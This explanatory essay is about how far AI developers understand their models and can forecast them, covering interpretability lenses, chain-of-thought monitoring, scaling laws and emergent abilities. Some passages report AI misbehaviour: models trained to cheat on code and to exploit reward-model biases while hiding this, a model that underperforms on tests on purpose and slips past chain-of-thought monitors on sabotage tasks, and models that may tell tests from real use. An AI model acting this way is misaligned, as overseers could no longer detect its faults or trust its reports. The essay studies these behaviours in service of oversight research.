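The ranking often contains words that appear nowhere in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones partway through. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer, and when they replaced the soccer component with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

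They also tried the lens on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a fault. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens's top-ranked words at the start of its reply included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The other had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its rankings even on unrelated prompts, but never in a normal model's rankings.

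These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew what each fault was. For the cheating model, they counted words from a fixed list about deception. Someone looking for an unknown fault in a new model would not know which words to count. The lens also misses a lot. The part of the model's internal numbers that it picks out never accounts for more than 10% of their variance, its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in one token. When Anthropic stopped Claude from using the part the lens picks out, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. The absence of worrying words is therefore weak evidence that a model has no worrying aim. The method does work outside Anthropic, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

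### The reasoning that people can read

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Companies can read this text, unlike the model's weights, and they use automatic monitors to search it for signs of misconduct. It has never been a full record of the model's reasoning. The model that worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence wrote nothing about the calculation, and Rane cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave persuasive explanations that did not match how they had reached their answers. Still, a model that needs many steps for a hard task will usually write some of them down. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called monitoring chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, Gizmodo reports.

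OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, describes the model as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and finds it across most lengths of output.

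OpenAI points out that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Some of this improvement could come from Astra writing less down, if the flags depend partly on its written reasoning and not just on its actions. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought.

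A model's design may also make it harder for its makers to understand. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes the numbers through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning, though they said it did not necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

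### The development process

Until recently, the makers could at least say that people had written the training code and chosen the design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared programs in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

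How well engineers understand the merged code depends on how much of it somebody has read closely, which these percentages do not measure. Program code is far easier to read than weights, and an engineer who reviews a script closely may understand it as well as if she had written it. Banks have also run programs for decades after their authors retired. But suppose Claude writes a script to remove duplicate documents from the training data, and the script also removes most of the poetry. If no one has read the script carefully, the engineers may notice only that the finished model is bad at verse, and look for the cause in the wrong place.

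AI systems now help design new models as well as write code. OpenAI credits AI with "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent pretrained models, though it attributes most of its faster progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing. It suggests that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many improvements to pretraining in quick succession, much as it recently did with solutions to open problems in mathematics. OpenAI doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will move fast enough for developers to use all of these improvements. It proposes common limits, based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought.

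### Outputs that nobody has time to check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. A mathematician who checked one a week would need almost fourteen years to get through them all. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

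If the Lean software accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, however strange the proof is and whoever wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof.

Philosophers argued about a similar case around 1980, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart describes how Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because mathematicians could not check it by hand, and how Paul Teller replied that they had surveyed it with a computer's help. Teller's answer seems good enough if the question is whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem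 holds. If no one has studied a Lean file, they are left in intellectual debt, even if they have no doubt about the result.

Software can't check most of what AI systems produce the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. It can't certify, for example, that a legal memo gives good advice or that a plan for an experiment is worth its cost. People can spot-check such work, which will catch common errors but tend to miss rare ones.

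### Is the loss gradual?

It is plausible that understanding declines steadily as models grow. Kendiukhov presents opacity as a consequence of scale and lists scalability among the great challenges for interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic's larger models are even more complicated than the one in which it found 30 million features. However, neither measures how understanding changes with model size.

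Researchers could test directly whether makers understand less of a larger model by giving teams the same questions about a small, a medium and a large model, with the same number of hours for each, and comparing how many they answered correctly. The evidence so far is less direct, and some of it goes against the assumption that understanding declines with size. Kendiukhov reviews a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, who found that a mechanism called an induction head formed in every model with more than one layer. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head finds what followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dalloway" more likely. What researchers had learned from tiny models was therefore still useful in bigger ones, at least for something this simple. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on a smaller and a larger Claude model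 as well as on Sonnet. When they told the models to think about something, it tended to show up in the lens more often in the larger ones.

In theory, a system can also remain understandable as it grows. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that large systems sometimes allow shorter descriptions than their parts do. Engineers build bridges without using quantum mechanics, and a few quantities such as mass and pressure can describe a fluid without tracking each molecule. If a large network organised itself in a similar way, people could understand it without tracking every weight. Krakauer and colleagues see little sign of this in language models so far. They quote Anthropic's researchers, who found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seemed able to describe the mechanisms faithfully, even in fairly simple cases.

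Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose researchers identify 30 million of a model's 1 billion concepts, and a few years later identify 1 billion of the 10 billion in its successor. The share they understand has risen from 3% to 10%, but the number of concepts they don't understand has also risen, from 970 million to 9 billion. Someone who wants to use the model for science may be pleased with the first change, while someone worried about a single hidden aim will pay more attention to the second.

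For written reasoning, there is a measured decline from Sol to Astra, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in design as well as size. OpenAI calls the decrease substantial, so "gradual" doesn't describe it well. The company also predicts that its main methods of checking alignment will degrade further as loss falls.

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capability. In 2025 he bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan, able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. But he also thought that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. If these dates are right, such systems could arrive before researchers understand them well enough to diagnose their problems, even if that understanding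 improves every year.

### Understanding and prediction

Understanding a system and predicting it are different abilities, and people can have either one without the other. Chemists at Bayer made aspirin in 1897, and researchers took most of a century to explain how it works. In the meantime, doctors could predict quite well that it would bring down a fever. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has stated that its mechanism is unknown. Regulators approved it because trials had shown what it does to patients.

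Wolfram studied Rule 30, a grid of black and white cells whose rule anyone can learn in a minute, but he found no way to get the millionth digit of its middle column without working through the rows before it. Humphreys writes more generally that some patterns "can only be arrived at by simulation".

However, watching such a grid can teach people things that are not obvious from its rule. John Conway's Game of Life also follows a fixed rule, and one common shape in it, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A player who recognises a glider can predict where it will be in 4,000 steps, if nothing gets in its way, without computing the steps between. Interpretability researchers hope that features will give them similar shortcuts for predicting some of what language models do.

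Strictly speaking, safety requires predicting what a model will do. A hospital wants to know that a model won't recommend a lethal dose, and if it could be sure of that, it wouldn't need an explanation of how the model's weights work. For many uses, good statistics from past cases would be enough, as they are for drugs.

Drug trials give good predictions because a tablet has the same effect on a patient in a trial as on a similar patient at home. Even so, some harmful combinations of drugs are discovered only after the drugs are on sale. With trained models, the gap between trial and use can be much wider. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. The classifier's excellent results on ordinary photographs hadn't revealed this weakness, because nobody had searched for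 pictures like that one. A language model may also be able to tell a test from real use, so its behaviour could differ between the two.

When the trial doesn't resemble the use, makers need some other basis for prediction, and the obvious one is knowledge of how the model works inside. They don't need to understand all of it. An engineer who knew how a model represents the aim of deceiving its users, and could detect that aim reliably, would know what she most needed to know, even if she didn't understand how the model writes poems. Gurnee and colleagues have shown something like this for two faults that other researchers had planted. A company whose model drafts letters can manage without such knowledge, since a bad letter does little harm and somebody will probably read it before it goes out.

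## What can be forecast before a large training run

Before a training run starts, there is no model to examine, and a practice run at full size would cost too much, so the makers have to forecast from smaller models they have already trained. These forecasts work well for loss and less well for test scores, and nobody has a method for forecasting an ability that no test covers yet.

### The scaling law for loss

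Suppose engineers train a series of models in the same way but use more compute each time, where compute means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve of the form

L(C) = E + aC^(−b),

where L is the loss and C is the compute. Engineers choose the other three numbers, E, a and b, so that the curve fits the results of the small runs. They then read off the loss for a much larger C.

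E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what a writer will put next. Suppose that after a certain passage half of all writers continue with "yes" and half with "no". A model does best by giving each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693. A model that gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20% has an average loss of 0.916. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that a model's expected loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the lowest average loss any model could achieve, plus a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. In the example the entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.223, and training can reduce only the penalty.

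The term aC^(−b) is that penalty, where a is its size for a model trained with one unit of compute and b determines how fast it shrinks as compute increases. If b is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the penalty, and halving the penalty takes 1,024 times as much.

In an invented example, a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 2.000, 1.691 and 1.446. The curve L(C) = 0.5 + 1.5C^(−0.1), where C is compute and L is loss, passes through all three points. The company plans a run of 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times the largest of the three runs. Since 1,000,000^(−0.1) is 0.251, the second term is 1.5 × 0.251 = 0.377, and the forecast loss is 0.877.

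The forecast depends heavily on the precision of the measurements. If the company rounds its three losses to 2.00, 1.69 and 1.45 and fits the curve again, the floor moves from 0.5 to 0.63 and the forecast from 0.88 to 0.92. That change in the forecast is about half the difference between OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Real teams use more than three runs, which helps, but a small error in the small runs still grows when the curve is extended to the large one.

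Accurate forecasts also require well-tuned small runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. Every training run has settings that engineers choose beforehand, such as how far each step shifts the parameters. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a usable curve. With 64 they could see a curve, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were far more sensitive to their settings than larger ones, so a badly tuned small run can have a high loss for reasons that would not affect the large run.

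A company can also use its compute inefficiently. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, as compute increases, parameters should grow much faster than training data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues write that early language models were under-trained because their makers had followed the first result. A forecast made under the first rule could have been accurate for the model it described, even though the same compute could have trained a better one.

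Nobody knows the value of E for real text. A measured loss gives an upper limit, since no model's loss can be lower than E. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares open models from several companies on recent text. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, has a loss of 0.334 per byte, in natural logarithms. E for that text is therefore at most 0.334, but it could be much lower, and a different text would have a different E.

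### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known success of this method is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form above to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's partial results, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

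The second forecast was about coding ability, measured on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each require a short Python function. OpenAI measured how often models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute solved each problem. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell approximately as a power of compute, much like the penalty in the loss curve. Because of the logarithm, a rise in pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%, so this measure shows improvement on hard problems long before the ordinary score does.

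OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was an impressive result, but OpenAI had to choose its problems carefully to get it. The method works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once, given enough attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore could not have forecast a skill that the small models lacked entirely, which is when a forecast would be most useful. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the formula to models that get k attempts at each problem and adds a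 floor, as in the law for loss. The floor shrinks as k grows and is effectively zero by about 100 attempts, leaving a pure power law. However, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useful only to somebody who can identify the correct answer, for example with an automatic checker, and a person asking for medical advice cannot do that.

OpenAI also reported a trend that would have misled a forecaster. A task called Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict" and that it hoped to register forecasts for a range of them before future large training runs.

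A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had described the same combination of predictable loss and surprising skills in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They collected cases in which a skill stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Researchers disagree about how much of such a jump is real and how much comes from the way they score the test.

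Either way, the loss would have given no warning, because it averages over all the text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.000005, far too little to notice on a loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues add that some abilities stay unknown even after training, until somebody happens to ask for them. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject they liked.

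Companies have good reasons to invest based on such an incomplete forecast. If loss falls predictably, and lower loss tends to go with better results across many tasks, a company can expect a larger model to be worth more without knowing what it will be good at. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this predictability drives the rapid development of large models, but that not knowing a model's specific abilities in advance makes it hard to foresee what will happen when people use it.

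### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Pachocki's figures are log-perplexity, another name for the loss, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains.

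Perplexity turns the loss into a number that is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Converting log-perplexity to perplexity depends on the base of the logarithm. Researchers normally use natural logarithms for this loss, and the table does too. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 then becomes a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.69, and the 0.76 of the model that began to solve open mathematics problems becomes 2.14. If the logarithms were to base 2, the two values would be 1.99 and 1.69.

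| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki says he cannot name |

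The last row is a strange forecast because Pachocki gives a fairly narrow range of losses without knowing which capabilities will appear there, and OpenAI may have no test for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, replied that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Du et al. (2024) had proposed sorting abilities by loss before the post appeared. They called an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, whatever their size. One advantage is that loss reflects improvements in training methods as well as in scale. That matters for OpenAI's series, whose models come from almost four years of changing methods. The series is therefore not a scaling curve like the one used to forecast GPT-4, which holds the training method fixed and varies the compute. Nobody can predict the results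 of research by fitting E, a and b to a few small runs.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies' losses are hard to compare because they test on different texts and train on different data. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also leaves out advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and he expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will go with larger gains in ability.

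The last point affects how to interpret the step from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where he expects new abilities. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, the step removes 27% of the remaining penalty, from 0.26 to 0.19. If the floor is 0.65, it removes 64%, from 0.11 to 0.04. These could be very different amounts of progress, and the series doesn't show which floor is closer to the real one.

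Critics have focused on what the loss does not measure. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz supports publishing the losses but points out that they barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. He concludes that nearly all of the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

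Part of the flat stretch could come from the unit of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. Two models might have the same total loss of 200 on a passage that one tokenizer cuts into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model's loss would be 0.80 per token and the second's 1.00, although they predict the passage equally well. A switch to longer tokens would therefore make later models look worse than they are, unless OpenAI corrected for it. Mowshowitz also reports a broader concern from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out data.

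Comparing losses between companies is difficult but sometimes possible. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a loss of 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers can be compared because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and the models share a tokenizer. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that companies might report loss per byte instead, which removes the tokenizer from the calculation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* already reports loss per byte for open models from different companies. But differences in training data still affect the comparison. A model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code, even if it is no better at anything else. Pachocki leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of his own series because their training data makes their predictions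 of code a poor guide to their general ability.

Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. A model that predicts text well will predict common mistakes well too.

Mowshowitz raises the harder question of whether the fall in loss caused the rise in mathematical ability. Almost everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that it did. Some controlled evidence favours Pachocki. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others, who found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. But OpenAI has probably changed its training data since GPT-3.5, and Microsoft's data is presumably different again. Equal losses for MAI-2 Base and the base model of Sol are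 therefore weak evidence that the two have equal skills.

### From loss to test scores

To forecast a skill from loss, a developer first forecasts the loss from compute and then forecasts a test score from the loss, using smaller models to learn how the two are related. In good cases the score follows a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found fairly regular scaling, and judged that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

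The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. In the earlier study, researchers had trained some models on a collection of web pages called C4 and others on a mixture called RedPajama. On a reading-comprehension test, the RedPajama models seemed to reach better scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when they measured it on computer code. OpenAI's series uses code, so a forecast of another skill from that series could depend on a choice Pachocki made for convenience in tracking pretraining.

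Small changes to a test also mattered. On a test of common sense, the scores of one research group's models rose and fell with no clear pattern, while those of another group's models followed a smooth curve. The two groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. These findings come from a reanalysis of two existing projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may remove some of the irregularity. Still, a developer can't assume a test will produce a smooth curve just because it did for someone else.

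*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains much of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. A model gives some probability to each available answer, and the answer with the highest probability is its choice. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 10% and the tempting one 12%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the model now chooses wrongly. To forecast the score, a developer also has to forecast the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which ordinary scaling laws don't cover.

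Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in turning a model's raw probabilities into the scores its makers publish made the results harder to predict from the compute used to train it. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the available answers added up to 100%, that share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

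Researchers at Apple replied that a developer can skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and fitted a direct law for the share of correct answers Q:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Krajewski and colleagues forecast a model's test score, Q, directly from its training compute. In their law, −ln Q is proportional to compute raised to the power −α. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q for guessing. Suppose a model gets 40% of answers right and α is 0.2. Then −ln 0.4 is 0.916. Ten times the compute multiplies this by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, which gives 0.578, so the forecast score is e^(−0.578), or 56%. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, compounds the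 errors of two fits, and their direct law did extrapolate better than that two-step method.

They held back their largest models and tried to predict their scores from those of the smaller ones. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These forecasts are useful to a company deciding whether to buy more chips.

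The extrapolation was short, though. The largest held-back model used 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, while OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 had spanned a factor of 1,000. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit any result less than five points above chance, because such results were too noisy. That is sensible for predicting how a skill will grow after it has appeared. But a developer whose small models all score at chance has no points to fit, so she can't use the law to predict when the skill will appear. The findings of Lourie and Krajewski therefore conflict less than they seem to. Scores on many established tests scale smoothly when one team controls the data, the model design and the scoring, but anyone who combines results from different teams should expect much less regular scaling.

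*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a formula to forecast how a language model's scores will develop. NeuNeu uses the scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, whereas older methods use only the average of those probabilities. The individual probabilities can help NeuNeu distinguish between models that have the same average loss but are good at different things. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the curve used the true future loss. NeuNeu also gave a range for each forecast. The ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow.

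However, NeuNeu needs data from the first 20% of a training run before it can forecast the rest. A company could use it to stop a disappointing run early, or to prepare tests for a skill that is growing faster than expected, but not to decide whether to start the run. The tests of NeuNeu also covered only models with at most 12 billion parameters and tasks that somebody had already written down.

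All of these methods forecast pretraining, so they leave out post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to include post-training by using test results from thousands of finished models. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. With 10^24 operations, that score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems. A developer can treat these scores as estimates of what a good team could achieve, after post-training, with a given amount of pretraining compute.

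Zhang and colleagues then checked whether boundaries estimated from older models held for newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the boundary because developers had found better ways to train for mathematics with the same compute. The check covered only amounts of compute that older models had already reached, so it tested whether forecasts hold over time, not whether they apply to larger models. Even under those easier conditions, a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low for mathematics, the field in which OpenAI's models later surprised their makers.

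They also found that the effect of post-training depends on the task. Before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining is thus more useful for predicting what a model will know than how well it will reason or follow instructions.

### The record of human forecasters

People who forecast AI for a living can consider more than curves, including new training methods, company spending, and rumours about what is coming. They have still tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that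 its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that benchmark trends overstate the improvement in real work. He interprets OpenAI's results on actual research tasks as flat.

These two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. A benchmark usually consists of separate problems with answers that a computer can check, which also lets developers train for it. A research job includes deciding which problem is worth solving and noticing when an apparent success is wrong. An expert who expected slow progress in both could have been badly wrong about the benchmark and roughly right about the job. Forecasting the next model's effects from its expected test scores requires estimating how scores relate to effects, and that relationship may change as developers get better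 at the tests.

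## Abilities that appear without warning

When a developer's small models all score at chance on a test, the developer cannot use those scores to predict when a larger model will do better. Researchers call skills that appear in larger models after such a run of flat scores "emergent abilities." Since 2022, they have debated whether the flat scores come from the models themselves or from the way people score them.

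### Four meanings of "emergent"

People use the word "emergent" to mean at least four things. An ability can be sudden, going from almost absent to useful over a narrow range of model sizes. It can be unpredicted, meaning nobody forecast it, or unintended, meaning the makers never trained the model for it. It can also be new in kind, meaning larger models do something different from what smaller ones do, not just the same thing better.

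An ability can have one of these properties without the others. Water turns into a different kind of thing, ice, over a fraction of a degree, but the change is predictable from the temperature. GPT-3, a general-purpose model, beat specialised systems on a trivia test, but scores on that test had risen smoothly with scale. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was unintended but partly predicted.

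The standard definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models alone. They took the broader idea, that a change in amount can bring a change in kind, from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (2025), which follows the idea from physics to sociology, credits them with making the comparison to a phase transition such as freezing "concrete and rigorous". That is generous, because their definition requires only that an ability be absent and then present. The idea that such abilities appear suddenly comes from their graphs, and the idea that nobody intended them comes from their remark that nobody had explicitly included these tasks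 in pretraining.

One of the graphs shows scores on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's basic design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which has much the same design as GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and it scored well above chance. OpenAI's researchers had therefore misjudged both what GPT-3 lacked and when the skill would appear.

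A skill can also appear at different sizes in different models, so a threshold measured on one company's models is a poor guide to another's. On a test of arithmetic, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data or a better design.

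### The mirage objection

According to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, most of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that a model's average loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of its number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero.

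Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability p of the right token is exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens, that the tester gives credit only if every token is right, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The expected score is then p^k. For a ten-token answer, it changes like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
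| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If researchers score only whole answers, a skill seems to appear suddenly between the top row and the middle one. If they count wrong tokens in the same answers, they can see that the weakest model, in the top row, already gets half the tokens right. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The weakest model gets about one whole answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

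Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. If errors always occurred together, so that every answer was entirely right or entirely wrong, the score would be p and the distortion would disappear. Errors in real answers fall somewhere between being independent and always occurring together.

To check the argument, they gave two kinds of arithmetic problem to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with size, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many digits would have to change to correct each one. They then tested the models on many more questions, and even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance would explain.

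Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed a jump. Two metrics, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores jumped, the jump vanished when they used the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

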